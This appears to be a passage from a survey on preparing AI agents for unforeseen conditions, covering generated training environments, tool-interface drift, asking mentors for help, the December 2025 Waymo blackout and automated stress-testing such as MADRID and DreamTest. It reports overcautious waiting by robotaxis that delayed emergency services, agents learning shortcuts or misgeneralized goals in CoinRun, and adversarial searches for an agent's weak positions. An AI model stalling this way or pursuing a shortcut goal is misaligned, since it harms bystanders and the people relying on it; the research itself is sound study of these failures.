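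But an agent can also learn useful skills in worlds that make no attempt at realism. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, used a program with no language model in it to invent people, connect them through family and friendship, and fill in a template article about each. The agent has to search these articles to answer questions such as who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent. After about 55,000 such questions, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about real Wikipedia articles, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on a harder and newer set called FRAMES. (The score measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one.)

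On tests that used the same edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions, a model with 3 billion parameters still averaged higher after training on those questions (56.7) than after training in the fictional worlds (52.2). Training in the fictional worlds gave better results on newer tests. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to memory. Before training, the model scored 8 points higher on questions about real things than on matching questions with invented names. Training on real questions widened that gap to 11 points, and training on fictional ones closed it.

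The agent learned to break a question into steps and search for each one, and this method carried over to real questions. The fictional worlds therefore had to require that skill. In one version, which added conditions such as an unusual hobby, the agent instead learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because the rare detail led straight to the right article. This hurt its performance on real questions. The evidence covers only small models and one kind of task, and the search tool worked the same way in training and testing. Still, it suggests that a designer should worry less about whether an imagined situation looks real than about whether it requires the same skill as the real one.

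### Using the language model as the simulator

A developer could also skip the code and have a language model reply to each of the agent's actions in place of the environment. The developer can then immediately simulate any situation they can describe, but the replies may be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 cases from 167 environments. Each model was given the complete state of a simulated application, an action, and the code that carries out the action, and had to predict the application's message and every resulting change to its records.

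The models predicted the records correctly at least 97% of the time when the action changed nothing, but the best model was right 23% of the time when it changed something. The models also invented facts. In one case, the action added three wildlife sightings made about 12 days apart. One model rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three others classified valid latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. In another case, the request was only for Toyota's shares, but the model that rejected the sightings as duplicates added a full analysis of Sony.

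A wrong state with a correct message is worse for training, because the agent gets no sign of the error. For example, an agent might be told that it had returned some equipment while the simulated records still showed the loan. When an action required at least three changes and the predicted records were wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right message in 50% to 64% of cases.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong value made the whole prediction wrong. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved values such as timestamps, which nobody could predict without running the program. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the test supplied the correct state before every action, so it didn't measure drift, the build-up of errors when a simulator fails to carry earlier changes forward. Results would presumably be worse over long episodes. Learned visual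 simulators carry a similar risk, but a program written by a language model, once it works, stores those changes itself.

### Whose foresight is it?

In LegoEnv, people chose office work as the subject and decided where to look for software and procedures. Two other systems from 2026 choose situations based more directly on the agent.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies existing environments to target the agent's weaknesses. A language model analyzes the agent's attempts, identifies what goes wrong, writes a modification, and keeps it if new attempts show that the difficulty is suitable. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the modified version may hide the mug in a drawer or shorten the room's description to two sentences. The original verifier still checks whether the agent succeeded, which avoids the most common fault in LegoEnv. The same underlying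 model serves as both designer and agent.

The agent's weights stayed fixed in the main experiments. The system extracted written advice from the practice runs and gave it to the agent in new tasks. The largest gain, 9.0 points, was on unfamiliar types of household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, where success rose from 61.4% with advice from the original environments to 70.4% with advice from the modified ones. The gain was 2.9 points on familiar household tasks and about 2 to 3 points in web, programming and office tests. When Huang and colleagues instead trained a smaller model's weights with reinforcement learning, the modified environments helped on familiar household tasks but not on unfamiliar ones, where success was 88.8%, compared with 89.6% for the originals. The strongest evidence of robustness therefore depends on how the agent learned from its practice.

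Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, go further by training one model both to write environments as programs and to solve them. They adapt the idea of regret. The model writes a hint along with each environment, and its reward for designing the environment includes

average return with the hint − average return without it

In one generated task about audio, the average return was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. Like true regret, the estimate is close to zero for mastered and impossible tasks. The hint replaces PAIRED's second agent. The estimate makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% favours tasks that the agent wins about half the time.

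Without new documents to draw on, the designer soon produced repetitive environments. On a scale where 1 means that all the environments are completely different, diversity was 0.68 when the model received fresh documents from a large collection in every round, and 0.04 when it didn't. Much of the novelty therefore came from the documents, even though the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

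The method raised the average score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of environments. In a separate run on tool use, scores on three tests rose by 13.9, 5.7 and 3.6 points. Liu and colleagues point out that the gains were larger on tests that more closely resembled the generated tasks, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from relevant practice.

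SPADE comes close to an agent that proposes its own situations, but the researchers still chose the documents and told the model which broad kind of task to write. Its reward also depends on what the agent can nearly do, while EnvHarness depends on what the agent does badly. Neither estimates where people will use the agent, so either may train it to fix a weakness that never matters. A developer can supply some of this foresight in ordinary language, and a language model can turn it into training. When Huang and colleagues told their system that an agent was submitting software fixes without testing them, it wrote a rule that rejected any submission until the agent had run the tests.

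### Agents that list what could go wrong

Agents can also try to anticipate failures while they work. In *Devil's Advocate* (2024), an agent considers how its next action might fail, prepares alternatives, and goes back to try one if necessary. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole plans in *PreFlect*. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and grouped the failures into three types: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an ineffective tool, and checking sources superficially. The agent looks for these errors in each plan before carrying it out. Using GPT-4.1, it solved 58% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of web research and tool use, more than any method they compared it with.

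In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a second model to warn the agent. It receives the agent's intended action and gives a warning only if it predicts a failure. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks. In a pilot study, forecasts up to the next subgoal worked better than forecasts of only the next observation or of the whole remaining task.

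These are large improvements, but the warnings come from experience. The second model learned from the agent's earlier runs in the same environments, and PreFlect's three errors are general planning mistakes. Neither covers the specific ways in which future conditions may differ from today's. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a language-model system in everyday use. Over eight weeks, the system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident in advance, although they stopped 87% from happening again. This is only one system, but few of the other studies examine real deployment.

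An agent might instead draw on its general knowledge. *SIMMER* (2026) prompts a planner to predict the effects of each action and look for hazards before committing to it. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives reason to doubt that agents can rely on prompts. The four models it tested often chose actions whose preconditions didn't hold, and passed up chances to inspect the situation first. They rarely recognised impossible tasks, even after a warning that some tasks might be impossible. The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 or 30 times as much without improving average success.

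### What happens when the tools change?

Changing an agent's tools without changing its task is a good way to separate robustness from practice. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions available to agents in 16 environments but still gave the agents a full description of what each action did. The table shows success on ALFWorld's household tasks, before and after two models learned from demonstrations that used the original names.

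| Model | Trained on demonstrations | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | no | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | yes | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | no | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | yes | 55% | 44% | 36% |

Training improved both Gemma and Qwen when the names stayed the same. When synonyms replaced the names, Gemma kept some of its gain, but Qwen did worse than without training. On a web-shopping task, another trained agent's score fell from 61.2 to below 5. Most models without this training coped well, which suggests that the new names weren't inherently harder. Some trained agents kept trying to use the old names. In other environments, trained agents often kept part of their advantage, so they had learned something about the tasks as well as the names.

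Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), this training raised a small model's accuracy with the original tools by 9.6 points, but the accuracy it lost when the tools changed grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. With the changed tools, the model was still about 7 points more accurate than before training, so a developer who tested only the original tools would overestimate the improvement. For a newer model that had already trained on tool use, the loss shrank slightly, from 10.2 to 8.4 points. Training on several versions of each interface reduced the loss to 19.8 points for the first model and 5.1 for the newer one. Adding a reward for consistent behaviour across versions improved the results further.

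Agents trained in generated environments have carried skills over to new material. LegoEnv's agents improved on applications they had never used, which memorised tool names can't explain, and PhantomEnvironments' agents answered questions about facts they had never seen in training. Neither result shows that an agent would notice if a familiar tool began to behave differently. SPADE's smaller gains on less similar tests also suggest that the benefit shrinks as conditions differ more from training.

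A simple check can repair some of the failures that occur when an agent's tools change. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed the inputs of tools, left outdated examples in their descriptions, and added similar tools as distractions. The added tools caused most of the loss in accuracy. A program then checked each of the agent's requests against the current description of the tool and gave the agent one chance to correct any errors. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5% on one test and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another, while simply retrying gave 61.0% and 72.7%. The researchers invented the changes, but nine of the eleven real updates they examined from Notion and Stripe were the same or similar. The check can't catch a correctly written request to the wrong tool.

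*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more than four thousand functions to choose from and made some unavailable during a task. The agents could often identify the right function for a job, but they struggled to form and carry out another plan when that function became unavailable, even with far fewer functions to search.

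## What should an agent do when no imagined situation fits?

An agent that meets a condition nobody imagined can't go back to training. It has to act on the hypotheses it already has, and all of them may be wrong. It can try to learn about the new condition as it goes, ask somebody, or choose an action that would be tolerable whatever the truth is.

### Confident in the wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian agent revises the probabilities of its hypotheses as evidence arrives. Its strongest guarantees depend on realisability, the assumption that one of those hypotheses is true. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, doubt that this assumption holds outside controlled settings. The world an agent has to model includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so any list of hypotheses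 short enough to compute with will leave something out.

The bridges from earlier sections, where crossing earns 1 or −3 and is worthwhile only if more than 75% are safe, show what can go wrong. Suppose an agent considers just two hypotheses, that 90% of bridges are safe and that 30% are, and thinks them equally likely. In fact 70% are safe. The agent reads inspection records for 100 bridges, 70 of them safe. Each safe bridge multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each unsafe one divides them by 0.7/0.1, or 7. The final odds are

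3⁷⁰ / 7³⁰ ≈ 110 million to one

The agent is now practically certain that 90% of bridges are safe. It expects to earn 0.6 per crossing but actually loses 0.2. More records of the same kind will only make it more confident.

Bayes' rule went wrong here because it compares hypotheses only with each other, and the winning hypothesis fits the records very badly. If 90% of bridges were safe, a sample of 100 would include 30 or more unsafe ones about once in 40 million samples. An agent that calculated this probability would know that something was wrong, although not what. Adding a 70% hypothesis would solve the problem in this case, but it wouldn't help if bridges failed only in frost and the agent had no concept of frost.

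### Learning the level while acting

An agent that doesn't know which level it is in can try to find out. Rigter describes the standard way to formalize this, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent's state consists of the ordinary state plus its current belief about the environment. Both change as the agent acts, so a plan can account for what the agent will learn.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has to make ten trips across a floor that is equally likely to have good or poor grip. Driving fast earns 10 points per trip on good grip and loses 20 on poor grip, while driving slowly earns 4 on either. Always driving slowly earns 40 points in total. But if the robot first brakes once to learn which floor it is on, losing 1 point, it can then drive fast on the good floor for 100 points or slowly on the poor one for 40. Its average total is 69, including the point lost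 to braking. A Bayes-adaptive policy brakes first because its planning includes the value of the information.

Calculating exact beliefs usually takes too much computation, so researchers often use meta-learning, or learning how to learn. They give a network memory and train it on many levels, without any input that identifies the current level. Rewards count from the first step, so training favours behaviour that gathers useful evidence early and then uses it. In deployment, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. The walking robots that estimated their surroundings from recent movements worked in a similar way.

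Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, built an agent that adapts to games and robot tasks it never trained on, without any change to its weights. It receives a few expert demonstrations from the new environment. At each step, it retrieves the 19 demonstrated states most similar to the current one, along with the expert's actions, and a network uses them to predict what to do. The agent mixes this prediction with the action from the single closest state. If d is the distance to that state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the copied action has a weight of

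e^(−10d)

This is about 90% at a distance of 0.01 and 5% at a distance of 0.3. The agent therefore copies the expert when the situation is nearly identical, and otherwise relies on what it learned in other environments.

REGENT did better in unseen environments than JAT, an open-source generalist agent with 1.4 times as many parameters, even after JAT had trained further on demonstrations from those environments. But an untrained agent that copied the closest demonstrated action matched or outperformed the leading generalist agents. Much of the adaptation may therefore come from the demonstrations, which exist only if an expert has already mastered the new environment.

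Without an expert, the agent has to learn from its own mistakes, which works only if it survives them. The delivery robot could test safely because a skid at low speed does no harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite case, a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't know in advance which is which, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by judging an agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets that standard perfectly, because no other action would earn it more reward there.

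Prior knowledge can help an agent avoid dangerous tests. Rigter proposes a risk-averse version of Bayes-adaptive planning, which maximises conditional value at risk instead of the expected return. Such an agent would avoid a test that is disastrous under one of its hypotheses, but it would not be protected from a danger that none of them includes.

### Asking before it is too late

A mentor can tell the agent which action leads to Hell without the agent trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is enough. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37%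 chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own must therefore approach zero, not just its average rate of mistakes. The share of steps on which it asks must also approach zero.

Their first result is negative. In general, an agent that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is "local generalisation", which says that advice about one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

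| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, π is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the mentor's advice for one situation in the other adds at most half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

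This is an advance on Bayesian methods because the agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds that includes the true one. It does need to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, so a form of realisability assumption remains, but it is now about the mentor, whom people may understand better than the world.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent earns nearly as much as the mentor in an environment with irreversible mistakes, infinitely many states and no resets, and it asks less and less often. The guarantee is very slow to take effect, however. If n numbers describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to

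T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about 4 million times as many with ten. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible, but not that a robot with a camera could do it in a useful amount of time.

### Can an agent tell that a situation is new?

The theory assumes the agent has a sensible measure of similarity, but real agents have to learn one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested how well they do this in CoinRun. The researchers reproduced Langosco's agent, which runs right and ignores the coin, and trained an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on the expert's levels and let it ask the expert for an action whenever some measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold.

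Asking for help takes the expert's time, and the right trade-off between that time and mistakes depends on the use. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a request, an agent should ask whenever the expert would reduce its chance of a mistake by more than one percentage point. The researchers therefore put no penalty for asking in the reward, and compared how often the agent reached the coin at each rate of asking.

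Letting the agent ask for help when it was undecided between actions worked better than giving it no help, under all five measures of indecision tested. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended as usual. The team then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detection method that learns what normal observations look like and flags those that differ. It did better on the agent's internal features than on raw images, where the coin takes up few pixels.

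However, none of these methods beat asking at random. Random requests clearly outperformed the measures of indecision and did about as well as the novelty detector, probably because some of the requests came early enough to be useful.

The team showed that better timing was possible by training two further policies on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask, which no real developer could do. Both did far better than random asking. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and used ledges as its cue. This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The agent could earn full reward in training without noticing the coin, so it never learned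 to detect it, even though the coin's position was what changed in the test levels.

Disagreement among several agents is another possible warning sign. In an earlier CoinRun experiment, the Oxford research group OATML used the spread of five agents' value estimates to predict falls into lava. The spread clearly helped when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the fall was one step away. It helped less for falls up to ten steps ahead, or after training on 200 levels. A jump lasts about five steps and the agent can't steer in mid-air, so by the time the warning was most reliable, the agent often could no longer avoid the fall.

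### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

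Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. The cars wait for a reply, so some stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

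The filing lists 1,593 times when a car stopped for two minutes or more and needed outside help to continue. Some later reports described these as 1,500 stalled cars, but the same car could stop more than once. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove away by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

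Waymo says human confirmation did become a bottleneck, but it is less clear how much of the disruption this explains. Waymo says the stops also include cars held up by traffic or by other drivers' erratic behaviour, and it has not published a breakdown. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

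A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars. Each can handle two a minute, and ten a minute normally arrive, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait seven and a half minutes. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The line for emergency services was overloaded too, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

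Plaut and colleagues' mentor, by contrast, always answers before the agent has to act, and helps only one agent. Their guarantee limits how often an agent asks over a long period, but a fleet can ask rarely on average and still send all its requests in the same hour. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that robotaxis were also blocking each other, so assistants might have to move them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

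A novelty detector in each car probably wouldn't have helped, because a dark traffic light was familiar and each car's caution was appropriate. The number of cars sending requests about dark lights at once was new, and only someone watching the whole fleet could see that. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and staff can now mark an area as being in a blackout. A company representative explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such an area no longer need to send requests about dark lights.

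These repairs are sensible, but people made them after the event and to handle power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a storm flooded some of the city's streets, several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again.

### Acting cautiously when nobody answers

An agent that gets no answer needs another way to decide. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study a robot that waters house plants and sees its reward in only one half of a room, as if its owner were watching only that half. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The robot trains a neural network on the rewards it sees to predict rewards, and uses those predictions throughout the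 room.

When both halves contained the same plants, this worked very well, and the predictions were equally accurate in the watched and unwatched halves. The researchers then put cacti in the unwatched half only. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though its predictions had been excellent wherever anyone could check them.

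To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. As in WAKER, disagreement between the models indicates where data are lacking. At each update, the algorithm draws ten models and improves the policy according to the most pessimistic one, or the average of the five most pessimistic. This approximates conditional value at risk, where the risk here comes from ignorance about the reward. This time, the watched half contained both ordinary plants and cacti, and the unwatched half also had five new types of plant.

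Without the cautious method, the robot watered one of the new types about 4 times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants in the watched half. The numbers that represent this type are the exact opposite of those for a cactus, so the network apparently treated it as especially worth watering. With the most cautious setting, the robot watered it about 0.8 times per episode. It also watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often than without the method, probably because many models together predict better than one.

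The experiment is encouraging but very small, with a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of 100 steps. The robot had also seen that water harms some plants. If it had seen only plants that benefit from water, the 500 models might all have made the same mistake about cacti.

The robot could also safely leave a plant alone, because doing so has no penalty in this simulation, whereas a real plant may die if nobody waters it. In San Francisco, a car that waited at a junction was being cautious by its own criteria, but it was also in the way of ambulances. A designer who adds a cautious fallback has to decide which action is safe in conditions that nobody has foreseen.

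### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid assuming realisability. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some of those probabilities unspecified. The agent assumes only that the true distribution is somewhere in the set.

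For example, the agent at the bridges could adopt the hypothesis that between 60% and 90% of them are safe, without assuming any value in that range is more likely than another or that all are equally likely. In the worst case, crossing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Staying is worth 0, so the agent stays and avoids the confident Bayesian's loss of 0.2 per bridge. If 85% of bridges were safe, it would miss out on 0.4 per bridge.

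This resembles worst-case training, but infra-Bayesian agents can combine sets with ordinary probabilities. An agent might think it 80% likely that one set is right and 20% likely that another is, and revise those figures with experience. It values a plan at

min over the set of [ λ × (expected return under μ) + b ]

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight, and b is an offset that starts at zero. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the return that the plan would have earned in them goes into b. If the plan would have earned 4 in a future that had a probability of one half, b rises by 2. Without this bookkeeping, the agent might change its mind about which distribution is the worst, and abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

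Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working version of such an agent for reinforcement learning. They first tested it with hypotheses that each contained only one distribution, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Their next test had two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process resets both probabilities before every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has paid better for a long time, since a hostile process could lower that machine's probability once the agent switched. The test illustrates a partial description well, because the agent has no model of the process. It is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because the ones in the comparison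 were certain of a single pair of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed pairs as equally likely would also choose the second machine.

The team also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. Similarly, human drivers may adjust to what they expect a driverless car to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy. The infra-Bayesian agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the payoffs and the accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn.

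In the most informative experiment, the agent has to learn which of two machines pays out 70% of the time and which pays out 30%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world and plans for the worse one.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
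|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the badly informed Bayesian agent suffered, and did exactly as well as the well-informed one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it do much worse than the Bayesian agent. Each wrong choice there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so its regret of 39.6 means it played the worse machine 99 times, while the Bayesian agent played it once. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, but the agent ignores the likelihood.

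The badly informed Bayesian agent had the true kind of world among its hypotheses but assigned it a low probability. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a wrong prior, not of a missing hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent was safe because the researchers had told it that a machine might be a trap.

The program handles only single choices with a few possible outcomes and a few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues are working on tasks with several steps, and they list continuous states and neural networks as open problems. A driverless car would need all three. Its designers would also have to write partial hypotheses broad enough to cover a flooded street, but not so broad that the car stays in the depot.

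## How can readiness for unseen situations be tested?

Every test consists of situations that a person or program came up with, so passing it is weak evidence that an agent can handle other situations. Langosco's CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level, and Waymo's cars had handled smaller power cuts before the one in December 2025.

### Changing one feature at a time

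Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, compared two agents that look the same from observation alone. Each walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the left or right end. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard mazes the floor type always indicates which side the pill is on. Agent A trained only in standard mazes, while agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. In standard mazes, A goes to the correct end about 99% of the time and B 99.6%.

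The analyst then decides at random whether to move the pill to the other end, without changing the floor. B still finds it 99.6% of the time, but A finds it 54% of the time when it is on the left and 47% when it is on the right. A had been using the floor to decide where to go. When the analyst changes the floor instead of moving the pill, A goes to the end the floor indicates about 99% of the time, and B does so about half the time.

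The calculation shows why watching isn't enough. The probability that an agent goes left after the analyst puts the pill on the left is

P(left | analyst sets pill left) = Σ over floors f of P(left | f, pill left) · P(f)

In the standard mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so an observer sees only one term of this sum. The intervention weights each floor by its overall frequency, which is one half. If A goes left 99.6% of the time on one floor and 1.3% of the time on the other, regardless of where the pill is, the sum is about 50%.

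The analyst could find the problem by moving the pill, knowing only that the agent should follow it and without suspecting that the floor mattered. This makes the test much more useful than a list of possible mistakes, although Déletang and colleagues point out that working out what the agent follows instead can be much harder. In Abdel Sadek's terms, the analyst builds distinguishing levels after training. But the experiment is better evidence against A than for B, because B had trained on every combination in the test. Its score therefore doesn't show how it would cope with a third kind of floor.

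### A search for bad positions in football

An analyst can change only so many features by hand. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, automated the work with a method called MADRID. They aimed it at TiZero, the strongest agent at the time for a simulated game of eleven-a-side football, which had trained for 45 days on a large computer system. They wanted a varied collection of weaknesses instead of many versions of one, so MADRID keeps an archive with a separate place for each kind of situation:

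1. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. Each cell has one place for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. That makes 8,160 places, and each can hold one level, meaning a set of starting positions for the ball and 20 players.
2. It fills some of the places with random levels, then repeatedly picks a stored level and shifts the positions slightly.
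3. It plays the new level for 128 steps, once with the reference policy against TiZero and once with TiZero against itself. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. The estimated regret is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's, averaged over four repetitions.
4. It stores the new level if the matching place is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the fourth, so its average is 0.75. If TiZero, playing against itself, concedes in one of four attempts and nobody scores in the other three, its average is −0.25. The estimated regret is then 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

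The level choosers discussed earlier had trouble estimating regret because they didn't know the best achievable return. MADRID instead compares TiZero's return with a reference policy's return from the same position. The reference policy can be much weaker overall, but if it does better from that position, the difference is, apart from luck, a lower bound on TiZero's true regret there.

From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies, so an ordinary test would have given little cause for concern. But in about 90% of the levels that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker policy outperformed it. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players always sprinted, and an opponent who ran slowly with the ball could get past three defenders and score.

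MADRID doesn't check whether a real match would ever reach these positions. Offside players are common in football, so the offside weakness probably matters in ordinary play, but some of the own goals may depend on unusual arrangements of players. The game is also partly random, so a search that keeps the highest of many estimates will keep some that are high by chance. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether training on the failures makes TiZero more robust, and left that to later work.

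### Searching inside a learned model

MADRID has to play out every level it considers, which is expensive when one run of a simulator takes tens of seconds. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, move most of the search into a world model. Developers normally keep a log of an agent's training, and DreamTest learns from it both how the environment behaves and how the agent acts. Given a new configuration, such as the layout of a car park, it imagines several episodes and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. The score for one imagined episode is

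Σ over steps t of P(episode ends at t) × P(failure, if it ends at t)

If an episode has a 30% chance of ending at step 10, with a 90% chance of a crash there, and a 70% chance of ending at step 20, with a 10% chance of a crash, its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages the scores of the imagined episodes and uses a search algorithm to look for configurations with a high average. It then runs the 50 most promising in the real simulator.

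The table shows how many of the 50 were new failures, averaged over ten runs. Each figure is for the search algorithm that worked best.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Parking between other cars | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving a winding road by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Between 24% and 43% of the proposals were therefore real, new failures. In the others, the agent succeeded or the failure was already in the log. The advantage on the humanoid task could be due to chance.

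Even so, DreamTest needs far fewer runs than random testing. Random testing found an average of 0.5 new parking failures in 50 runs, so it would need roughly 1,450 runs to find as many as DreamTest found in 50. Scoring 3,000 configurations takes about 30 seconds. The best results used ten models, each of which takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, but a developer can reuse them.

The log records how the agent did at various stages of its training, so Xu and colleagues reran the logged parking layouts with the finished agent, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. They also excluded exact repeats of known failures from their count. On the driving task, 33 of the 37 failures that one search algorithm found were repeats.

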